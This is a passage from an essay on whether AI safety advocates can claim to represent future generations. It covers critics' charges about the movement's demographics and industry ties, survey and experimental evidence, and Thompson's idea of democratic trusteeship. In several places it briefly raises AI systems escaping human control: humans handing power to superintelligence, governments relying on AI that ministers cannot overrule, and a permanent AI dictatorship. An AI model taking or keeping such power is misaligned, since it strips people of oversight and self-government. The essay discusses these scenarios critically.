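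History gives a rough check on these grades. A Londoner in 1850 who said that people in 2026 would not want cholera in their drinking water would have been right. Predictions about what later people will think of a policy are much less reliable. In 1919 the United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution, about as close as a country can come to deciding for its descendants. It repealed the ban in 1933, when many of the original supporters were still alive.

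Even the safest statement, that future people "will want not to be poisoned", holds only if it means that they will prefer clean air when all else is equal. People accept some poison in return for other things, as when they live beside a busy road to be near work.

"They will want to exist" could mean two things. One is that whoever is alive in 2150 will be glad to exist. Surveys of living people support this, but because of the non-identity problem, it doesn't help us choose between a pause in AI development and a race. The other is that people who never exist would have wanted to. No observation could support or refute that, because nobody would exist to have the wish.

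An advocate might say that people in 2150 will want governments to have signed a treaty limiting how much computing power a company may use to train an AI. Those people will probably approve if the treaty prevents a catastrophe with few drawbacks, but probably not if it pushes the work into secret military projects and delays cures for a century. The treaty's effects are uncertain, but researchers can investigate them without mentioning 2150. Adding that future people will agree with the researchers' conclusions gives an official no new information.

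This makes it hard for advocates to use future people's wishes in a government consultation. Nearly everyone who writes to a government about AI, including the companies, is against poisoning people in 2150. A statement about those wishes that is specific enough to support a particular law depends on the same disputed forecasts as the rest of the advocate's case.

### Who could reject the claim on their behalf

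Since people in 2150 can't reject a claim to represent them, someone else would have to do it for them.

Living critics can test part of what an advocate claims. Barnett and colleagues, for example, can tell a minister that an advocate's theory is wrong, and other readers can judge whether they are right. But if they told the minister that people in 2150 reject the advocate, they would be claiming to speak for those people too, with no more authority than the advocate has. A critic can find mistakes in a claim and show that it is disputed, but the people it is about still won't have given their view.

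Competition between advocates has similar limits. If one organisation tells the minister that future generations need a pause, and another that they need AI as soon as possible, the minister has to ask both for evidence instead of taking either at its word. That is an improvement, and courts rely on opposing lawyers for much the same reason. But future generations can't dismiss a bad advocate as a client can dismiss a bad lawyer, and the winner will be whichever organisation persuades the minister. The two organisations might also agree on something that people in 2150 would hate, and then nobody would point this out.

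Independent reviewers could do more, because they don't have to claim to represent anyone. Wijk and colleagues examined OpenAI's records, published what they found and said which questions they could not answer. Reviewers could treat an advocate's submission the same way, checking its factual claims, asking what evidence would change the advocate's mind, and comparing the advocate's old forecasts with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario this way, but outsiders would be less tempted to be generous. Such a review can expose a careless or dishonest representative. However, it makes the advocate answerable to the reviewers, and people in 2150 have no say in choosing those reviewers.

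People born soon will be able to judge the claims advocates made about them. If an advocacy organisation records in 2026 what children born that year will want at 20, those people can say in 2046 whether it was right. By then, any policy based on the prediction may be impossible to reverse, but a government could use the answers to decide how far to trust the organisation's claims about children born in 2046. Advocates prevent this check if they keep their predictions vague or delete them.

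Future people cannot reject the claim in Saward's sense. If only the people represented can make a claim acceptable, no one can acceptably claim to represent people in 2150, however good their forecasts are. Byskov and Hyams propose asking what those people would accept if they could, but this replaces future people's answer with our best guess at it. An advocate can still say what they think will be good for future people and how others could show that this is wrong. Living people can then reject the argument, and the advocate does not claim anyone's permission.

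### Appeals to the future for faster AI

People who want faster AI development also invoke future generations. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. He thought the human population could grow to 50 billion or more and then spread to other planets, and ended by saying that we owe something to the future.

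Andreessen's prediction about lost lives has the same weakness as an undated prediction of doom. If a government slows AI down and nobody can point to a resulting death, he can still say that a cure would have arrived without the slowdown. The claim also leaves out the chance that a delay would save lives by preventing a disaster, as it does in Bostrom's model when the risk is high. Andreessen would dispute the risk, but then he needs an estimate of it, and like Yudkowsky he has no past superintelligences to base one on. He could make his case easier to test by naming a disease and a date by which AI will have cut deaths from it.

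Andreessen's 50 billion people are no easier to consult than the people safety advocates worry about. But he doesn't say that they appointed him to speak for them, and his "we" refers mainly to people who share his optimism.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a stronger claim about future people's feelings in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He hoped that jobs a thousand years from now would look fake to us, and had no doubt that the people doing them would find them important and satisfying. Nobody can check this for a thousand years. It also assumes that people will still exist and have jobs, which is roughly what safety advocates worry may not happen.

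Barnett and colleagues don't invoke future generations in their essay, and their forecast that developers will notice and correct problems can be tested against each new incident. But the forecast shares a weakness with the theory they attack, because every problem developers fix will support it, while the failure that refuted it might kill everyone.

A minister who discounts a safety advocate's claim to speak for people in 2150 also has to discount that claim from anyone who promises those people a golden age. Discounting both claims doesn't decide the matter in favour of faster development. She still has to choose between a pause and a launch, and she can base that choice on how current AI agents behave, how well companies have controlled them, and what people now alive stand to gain or lose.

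## Whether the claims serve a narrow group

People who claim to speak for humanity can expect to be asked which part of it they come from. Critics of AI safety advocates complain that most of them are white men with similar educations, that they share an unusual ideology, that their warnings help AI companies, and that talk of extinction distracts governments from people AI is already harming. Each complaint needs its own evidence, since proof that advocates are sincere, for example, wouldn't change how few of them are women.

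### Who the advocates are

Nobody has counted AI safety advocates, but surveys cover two groups that many of them come from. One is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Of the 2,078 people who answered its 2024 survey, 68.8% were men (70.5% in 2020) and 75% were white. The average age was 32. About 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right. The other group is researchers who work on alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. About 125 of them answered a separate survey in 2024. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative.

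Respondents to both surveys were volunteers, so the true figures could differ. Many effective altruists are not AI safety advocates. When about 250 effective altruists rated possible causes, global health and animal welfare scored higher than AI risk.

Other experts on AI are not typical of humanity either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 81% of whom were men. A minister who ignored safety advocates because most of them are male would have to ignore most AI researchers too, including those who think the danger is exaggerated.

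Resembling a group doesn't give anyone authority to speak for it. Maria, the tenants' negotiator, could be the only pensioner in a block full of students and still represent them, because they elected her. An AI company could assemble a panel that matched the world's population by sex, age and country but included only people who agreed with the company, and that panel would have no right to speak for humanity.

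But a group's composition can affect what it notices. Men and women in the alignment survey disagreed about the field's aims, including whether the work requires an engineering background. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) points out that the field includes very few of the people AI harms most directly, such as content moderators in Nairobi and women whose faces appear in fake pornography. It also cites a 2025 poll in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. A movement with more women might therefore be more alarmed about AI, though not necessarily about extinction.

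The field is also close-knit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a study of its forums and prize competitions by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that members relied heavily on trust and reputation. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace most of the field's influential early articles to two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When a hundred people learned an argument from the same few texts, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had each reached it separately, because they may all have picked up the same mistake.

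### What the advocates believe

The harshest attack on the ideology comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym in the title of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) for seven overlapping schools of thought, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings.

Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenic tradition of the twentieth century, which ranked people by supposed intelligence, inspires the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. They say that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for the poor remain widespread in that effort. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets the builders escape accountability.

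Some of the history is accurate. Campos and Schiff describe close ties between early AI safety and transhumanism, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up AGI. It turned to countering the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that AGI could wipe people out. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan doubts that one label for so many loosely connected beliefs explains much. An idea's origins also can't show whether it is true. Medical researchers still test drugs using methods developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher, who was a committed eugenicist.

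Gebru and Torres also partly agree with some of the people they criticise. They want researchers to work on systems for defined tasks, which can have proper safety protocols, instead of AGI. The signatories of the superintelligence statement want something similar.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 about safety. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Silva and Oduro conclude that when the field talks about saving humanity, it has wealthy white Westerners in mind.

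They acknowledge that their categories produced part of this result, because a paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally count as ethics. About 94% of the safety papers also relied on automated measurements of models, which give little reason to name any group of people. Only 28 dealt with controlling AI systems, deception by them, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so if a low count showed a lack of concern, the field would also care little about catastrophe. Several papers showed that toxicity filters and similar safety tools harm speakers of African American English, and their authors presented all of them as ethics research. This smaller finding is more damaging, because safety researchers who don't regard the harm as their problem are unlikely to fix it.

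In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, criticised the field's "techno-utopian approach", their term for a mixture of transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism. They argued that few people hold these views, so a policy that depends on them imposes a minority's morality on everyone else. They wanted researchers to keep studying extinction, but to separate the question of how it might happen from theories about which future would be best, to recruit people with other outlooks, and to give the public a say in what the field recommends.

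It is useful for anyone judging a submission to separate claims that depend on a theory about the best future from claims that don't. The warning that AI could kill everyone alive needs no such theory. An advocate who says that humanity must fill the galaxy, so almost any sacrifice now is worthwhile, is relying on one and speaking for a small school of thought.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, objects to treating the prevention of extinction as a politically neutral priority just because nobody wants extinction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that putting it first gives less priority to concerns such as dignity and justice, which are harder to count. They also think longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy and leave governments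 unable to cooperate when a catastrophe threatens. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as a misaligned AI, though they admit that research is needed to establish how large the bias is.

They also accuse the field of treating AGI as inevitable, which leads people to discuss how to align it but never whether they want it. This criticism is fair to some company executives but not to campaigners who want to ban superintelligence. The complaint about neutrality applies best to advocates who multiply small probabilities by trillions of future lives. An advocate who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of extinction within 20 years can care only about people now alive and still make preventing it their top priority.

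### Who gains from the warnings

The warnings might also be good for business. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The following month the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. He was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where such claims came from. He argued that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, implying that AI is dangerous because it is the product of their genius.

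Loi and colleagues suggest another way in which worrying about extinction suits the companies. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. The worry therefore costs them nothing, while a rule against emotional manipulation by chatbots could cost them money this year. This argument holds for a company that only talks about extinction or pays for research on it, but it fails once governments act on the worry, because a ban on superintelligence would stop the companies from building the product that many of their investors are paying for.

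Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three theories of why AI companies might promote fears about AI, and thinks all three are clearly false. The first is that the fears are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that the companies want to distract the press from plagiarism and water use. The third is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that only a few large companies can satisfy.

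Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. Others were willing to lose money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also says such plots would be incredibly dumb, and points out that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology.

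The survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to contradict the first point. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of researchers gave an answer about existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, and another 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust surveys like Grace's because asking for the probability of a catastrophe leaves out other ways of thinking about risk. But both results can be right. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is happening now. Together, the two surveys suggest that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers but that few put it first, so advocates who do are unusual even among experts.

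Alexander makes a strong case that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still be profitable. A pharmacist may honestly believe that a drug is dangerous and also earn more if only pharmacists can sell it. Amodei's opinions in 2013 are weak evidence of whether a rule he supports in 2026 would help Anthropic. They do count against Ball's account of where the story came from, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning about AI years before today's leading companies existed.

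The influence also ran from the safety movement to the industry. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first investor. Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Defenders of the grant said it bought influence over safety, while critics said it helped OpenAI speed up AI development. People with such connections may be right about the risk, but they are badly placed to judge whether their friends' companies are making it worse.

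The effect of a particular policy is easier to establish than anyone's motives. Suppose a government made every company that trains a large model pay $50 million for a safety licence. The fee would be trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but it would force most start-ups out of the market. That would be regulatory capture even if everybody who supported the policy sincerely feared extinction. By contrast, a ban on superintelligence would fall hardest on the companies closest to building it.

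Some campaigners distrust AI companies but believe the warnings about AI's dangers. In its September 2026 statement, *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future asked for strict regulation that would not entrench the largest companies or undermine models that anyone can download. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative.

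### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the last complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They assigned participants to read five news items about AI causing a catastrophe, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none, as a control. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

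The table shows how far the people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group.

| Rating | First study (3,000 people) | Second study (3,000) | Third study (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
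| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Stories about catastrophe made people take catastrophe more seriously but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Only one result supports the complaint, a drop of 0.42 in the second study. It just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

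The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make readers forget about biased software. But they measured opinions immediately after one reading, and the critics worry about years of coverage and about institutions. Readers can become more concerned about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so a morning spent on extinction is unavailable for welfare decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

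Some advocates do rank problems in a way that would give present harms lower priority. Asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that once we are all extinct, the other issues will cease to matter. Silva and Oduro quote this as evidence that AI safety leaves no room for concerns about racism. His remark is true, but it also applies to every other cause, and nobody concludes that governments should stop funding cancer research until the risk of extinction is zero.

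There is little evidence about institutions. Silva and Oduro's count suggests that safety research grew alongside ethics research rather than replacing it. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 a year to 1,282, and ethics papers from 318 to 1,213. Ethics papers remained between 5% and 7% of all papers, though their share at the main technical conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. The count can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster without safety research.

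*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges one version of the complaint, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear, so one need not have caused the other. Nor does more investment necessarily mean less attention to present harms. To show that distraction occurs in government, a critic would have to find decisions where it happened, such as a cancelled hearing or a reallocated budget. Invitation-only meetings are a likely place to look because seats are scarce.

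### Advocates disagree about whose future counts

Calling AI safety advocates one narrow group also obscures a serious disagreement among them. Some think future AI systems could be conscious and that their happiness would matter as much as ours. Others want to protect humans and regard replacement by machines, even happy ones, as the disaster they are trying to prevent.

Dan Hendrycks sides with humans over AIs. He runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

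Arithmetic shows how someone could reach that position. Suppose one policy would certainly give ten billion people good lives. Another has a 50% chance of leaving nobody and a 50% chance of replacing humanity with a trillion digital minds, each as happy as one of those people. A total utilitarian who counts digital minds expects the second policy to produce 500 billion good lives, 50 times as many as the first. Someone who counts only humans expects it to produce none. Both could say they were thinking of future generations.

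*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) combines this worry with the complaint about who benefits. Williams argues that effective altruists have too many ties to the industry and are too willing to let machines take over, so humanists should lead instead. Critics of the industry have criticized its ties to effective altruism for years, but Williams wants stronger opposition to superintelligence.

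On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

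Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's distinction is a good defence of his own remarks, because a driverless car makes life-critical decisions but does not govern society. However, it isn't evidence of what his employees think. Altman and Wang run competing AI businesses, so their remarks are weak evidence about Anthropic too.

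Who should decide is a separate question from who counts. A person could believe that digital minds matter and still want humans to govern them, or could want an AI government that served only humans. But the answer to each question changes what an advocate for future generations is asking for. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* supports human control and opposes legal personhood for AI. If people in 2150 share their world with conscious machines, an organisation that followed the Declaration would speak for only some of the minds alive then.

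### Unions, churches and conservatives

Advocates can reply that their movement is no longer narrow, and point to the unions, churches and conservatives who back the Declaration.

This reply works best against the complaint about ideology. A Christian who thinks people are made in God's image, a trade unionist who wants to protect jobs and a utilitarian who counts future lives share few premises. If they all support limits on superintelligence, the case for those limits can't depend on transhumanism. Their agreement is also better evidence than agreement within one close-knit community, because they didn't all learn to think about AI from the same texts.

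The Declaration is less convincing as evidence of who runs the movement. At a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, the same month as the Declaration, Transformer's reporter saw between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. A list of signatories can become diverse much faster than the group of people who attend protests, draft the texts and meet ministers.

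Unlike most AI safety organisations, unions have members who can vote their leaders out. But those members joined to improve their pay and conditions, and a union that signs a declaration about superintelligence may be going beyond what they asked of it. Some churches elect their leaders and others don't. People outside a union or church get no vote in it, and the best-known members of this alliance are American.

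A wide coalition can also say less about extinction than a small one. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that advocates need allies with constituencies of their own, and that crowds will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up every concern will drop existential risk when legislators start to bargain. A 2025 poll cited by Transformer found that existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. If McCoy's strategy succeeds, a million people may march for safer AI, but an advocate who told a minister that they had marched against extinction would be misleading her.

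### What a narrow background can tell an official

Suppose the only tenants in a building who smell gas are four students on the ground floor. They are young, friends with each other, and all dislike the landlord. None of this affects whether gas is leaking, so the landlord should still send an engineer to test the pipes.

The students' background can still help the engineer. If they all noticed the smell only after one of them mentioned it, their four reports are little better evidence than one. If they never go upstairs, the engineer should also check the upper floors. Similarly, because most AI safety researchers are young men from similar universities, officials have reason to seek other reviewers and to look for harms that such people rarely suffer. The researchers' background is not a reason to assume they are wrong about the harms they have studied.

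Now suppose the students tell the landlord that the tenants have agreed to move out for six months. Here it matters a great deal that they are four friends from one floor, because the pensioners upstairs would have to move too and nobody has asked them. Adding a pensioner and a young family to the group would help it think of problems, such as stairs and schools, but the group still couldn't agree to the move on everyone's behalf. Similarly, if the staff of every AI safety organisation matched the world's population by sex, race and country, humanity would still have had no part in choosing them.

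## The argument for trustees

A two-year-old who inherits a house has no say in who manages it for her. Someone has to manage it all the same, or the roof will leak and the bills will go unpaid. Defenders of AI safety advocates can argue that people in 2150 are in a similar position:

1. People who make a decision should consider the interests of everyone it affects.
2. Some decisions affect people who cannot speak for themselves, including people not yet born.
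3. Ordinary politics neglects those people.
4. Their interests will get more consideration if someone speaks for them than if nobody does.
5. So there should be trustees to speak for them.

Nothing in this argument requires future people to authorise anyone, so it avoids the simplest objection to speaking for them.

### Who counts as affected

The first premise is a mild version of what political theorists call the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) define it as the idea that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. They illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet, which changes the weather in countries whose citizens have no vote in Texas. A company that built superintelligence in California would raise the same problem.

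The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he saw that it could have strange results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the outcomes mattered so much to them. The principle might also give people who pay more tax more of a say, if a decision affects them more. The theorist Robert Goodin accepts a very broad version, in which everyone in the world would vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Mark Warren's *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* is more selective and considers how a decision affects people's essential interests in developing and governing themselves.

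Tännsjö points out that if everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, and political decisions affect people not yet born, the principle is impossible to follow. Including only the affected people who are alive may be a poor second best, because it could bias the decision in their favour. His own solution is to argue from the non-identity problem that large political decisions do not affect distant generations in the ordinary sense.

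Asking for less than participation is easier. Fung and Gray count voting as only one kind of influence. Another is a rule requiring officials to review how a decision will affect people, including people who don't exist yet. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision harms people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the real problem may turn out to lie elsewhere. The first premise requires no more than this, so someone who finds worldwide voting absurd can still accept it.

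A rival, the all-subjected principle, includes only people whom the law binds, though Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. Beckman uses an idea similar to the all-subjected principle to argue that the living don't rule future people, who can repeal the laws they inherit. In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) replies that a law passed today will bind a child born tomorrow, and that people who were alive when it passed will outnumber those born later for decades. This reply doesn't help people in 2150, because those born after the law passed will have had the votes to repeal it long before then, so the case for considering people in 2150 depends on effects that no vote can undo.

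### Why democracies neglect the future

In *Representing future generations*, Thompson (2010) calls the neglect described in the third premise "presentism", a bias in the laws that favours present over future generations. He finds four sources of this bias in democracies.

One reason democracies favor the present is that people care more about near benefits and dangers than distant ones, and governments respond to those preferences. Another is the respectable idea that those who live under a law are the best judges of it. A politician who believes this will ask constituents how they expect a law to affect them, and only living constituents can answer. Politicians also hold office for a limited time, so even the well-meaning ones want results before they leave. Finally, older people are numerous and benefit from public policy. Thompson's example is American Social Security, which taxes younger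 workers, and eventually people who are now children, to pay for pensions on better terms than they can expect for themselves.

He sees some good in presentism, because a democracy is less likely than other governments to sacrifice a living generation for a zealot's distant utopia. This matters when campaigners on either side of the AI debate ask living people to accept a long delay or a large risk for the sake of the far future.

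Some people think the neglect is harmless because later generations will be richer. Thompson answers that wealth may not make up for irreversible damage. Rose adds that a dictator who makes his subjects comfortable still hasn't given them a say.

The third premise supports AI safety advocates less than they might hope, because Thompson distinguishes presentism from short-sightedness, in which people neglect their own later lives. An AI catastrophe in 2045 would kill most of the voters who had failed to prevent it. Ignoring that danger would be short-sighted, and the remedy would be to convince voters that they are at risk, which doesn't require a trustee for the unborn. Presentism better explains the neglect of slower dangers. For example, a country might hand over a few more decisions to AI systems each year and discover only after today's voters had died that it could not take them back.

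### Why justice and utility are not enough

Thompson thinks existing theories of justice would give too little help to politicians who tried to treat future people justly without appointing anyone to speak for them. Under many of these theories, rules are fair if everyone concerned would agree to them. But a society's rules affect who will be born, so it makes no sense for the agreement to include people who will not exist if it takes effect.

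Thompson's main example is the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society out of self-interest, without knowing who they were or which generation they belonged to. Rawls wanted them to choose a rule that each generation should save something for the next. But their choice can't change what earlier generations saved, so agreeing to save won't make them any richer, and they will save only as much as concern for their own children and grandchildren leads them to. Rawls later required them to choose a rule that they would want all previous generations to have followed. Thompson considers this a good starting point for representatives, but says it is far from self-interest and begins to look like trusteeship.

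Utilitarians have less difficulty with the question of who will be born, because they compare amounts of wellbeing regardless of whose it is. Thompson objects that this makes their reasons less persuasive, since most people are moved by the thought of making somebody worse off. Some utilitarians have suggested not publicising the non-identity problem, in case it makes people stop caring about the future. Maximising total wellbeing would also lead to Parfit's repugnant conclusion.

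His most important point applies even if one of these theories is correct. Democracies let citizens vote on taxes whether or not they understand what justice requires, because people disagree about justice and want to govern themselves. Even a minister who felt certain which AI policy would be just to people in 2150 would be deciding for people who might reasonably disagree with her.

### Protecting the power to decide

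Under Thompson's alternative, which he calls democratic trusteeship, living people should act as trustees of the democratic process so that later citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions. Control is competent when a majority can reach a settled and adequately informed judgment. The trustees aren't responsible for everything that might be good for future people.

Suppose a landlord offers each of his tenants £500 to let him turn the garden into a car park, and another £500 to abolish the tenants' association for good. A trustee responsible for the welfare of later tenants might oppose both offers, but one with Thompson's mandate would oppose only the second. Later tenants may prefer the parking, and if they don't, they can use the association to ask for the garden back. Without the association, they would have no way to decide together what to ask for.

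This makes ignorance about the future much less of a problem. Not knowing what people in 2150 will want is a reason to leave them the means to work it out for themselves. The trustees don't have to know which voting system or form of government later citizens will prefer, and should leave them as free as possible to change both.

Thompson offers two versions of the principle. The less demanding one requires living citizens to leave later ones at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have. He compares it to John Locke's rule that people may take land for themselves if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires living citizens to give later generations as much control as they can without reducing their own. He doesn't choose between them, but the choice could matter a great deal for AI. If a government already relies on an AI system its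 ministers can't overrule, the first version requires it to avoid handing over any more power, and the second also requires it to try to win some back.

Valuing self-government is also a choice we would be making for other people. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report Karnein's worry that respecting people's autonomy usually means respecting whatever they prefer. Rose notes that future people might be happy with less choice. He thinks some paternalism is unavoidable, because the living will shape later lives whatever they do, and recommends a "reflective paternalism" that at least takes this into account. Thompson can reply that he assumes less about future people than his rivals do. The two possible mistakes are also unequal, because people can change a democracy they inherit and dislike, but not a permanent AI dictatorship.

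### A tribune for the future

Thompson rejects proposals to give future people seats in parliament. One would give members of environmental groups a second vote, to elect representatives for future people. That would make votes unequal. Environmental groups also disagree with each other and don't cover all of future people's interests. Giving the second vote to members of AI safety organisations would cause the same problems.

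Thompson's model is the Tribune of the Plebs, an office in the Roman Republic that defended the common people. At the height of their power, tribunes could veto laws, intervene in trials and make lawmakers consider their proposals. Thompson would keep the duty to an unrepresented group, the independence from other authorities and some power over the legislative agenda, but not the tribunes' power to execute anyone who obstructed them.

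Modern trustees could be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. They might temporarily stop a measure that would seriously damage future democracy, and independent judges would then review their challenge. They might also make governments publish "posterity impact statements" to justify any loss of democratic capacity. Thompson calls these powers speculative gestures, not concrete proposals.

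The comparison with Rome fails on accountability. The plebs could not control a tribune during his term, but they existed and had elected him. Future citizens can't choose their trustees, and Thompson admits that they can't hold them to account either. He relies instead on the role's influence on the trustee. Someone whose job is to defend future citizens will tend to take on their point of view, as people in other jobs often take on the attitudes their work requires.

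But somebody alive has to notice when the trustee neglects the job. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey argue that independent offices for future generations need a clear brief and close scrutiny from parliament, auditors, interested groups and the media. Such scrutiny can show whether the trustee has kept to the brief, but not whether future citizens would be satisfied. Santos Campos doubts that such an arrangement counts as representation, because trustees stand above the people they serve, while a representative is supposed to treat them as equals.

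### Whether a trustee is better than silence

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, wrote that each person is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". His example was the British Parliament of his day, in which the working classes had no direct part. He thought its members sincerely wanted to help workers and were, if anything, too generous, but he doubted that any leading member could see a strike as the strikers did. A trustee for people in 2150 would know far less about their lives than those politicians knew about British workers.

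Mill's remark applies to people capable of managing their own affairs, and his remedy was to let them take part in government. People in 2150 can't take part now, so they can have only an unsafe guardian or none. Mill's reasoning favours the guardian, because he also thought that the interests of excluded people are always in danger of being overlooked when nobody defends them. His remark is a better argument for giving trustees a limited role than for having no trustees. He also warned that even sincere protectors should not prevent the people they protect from acting for themselves, which is close to Thompson's principle.

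A spokesperson sometimes does more harm than silence would. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, recalls a speech that the Black educator Booker T. Washington gave in Atlanta in 1895, after his host introduced him as a representative of Black enterprise and civilisation. Washington told white Southerners that agitating for social equality was folly, and promised them Black Americans' patient help. Black Americans had not elected him to make these concessions, but they could at least disown them, and W. E. B. Du Bois became one of his most persistent critics.

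Suppose a trustee for the future told a minister that later generations would accept permanent rule by AI in return for great wealth. The minister could then say that those generations had approved her policy, and none of them could contradict her. Without the trustee, she would have to defend the policy herself.

Trustees might also use their power for their own ends. Thompson recognises this danger but thinks trustees are more likely to have too little power to do any good. He is probably right about an office that can only ask questions and delay laws. The danger would be greater with an office that could stop a company from training its next model, because the company's rivals could gain billions from the decision and would have a strong reason to influence who is appointed.

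Honest trustees could still disagree. One might argue for a worldwide ban on superintelligence because superintelligence could end self-government. Another might reply that enforcing the ban would require monitoring every large computer on Earth, and that this much surveillance could also end self-government. Both arguments would be within Thompson's mandate. A broader mandate would lead to more disagreement, since Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey expect interests to conflict both between future generations and within them.

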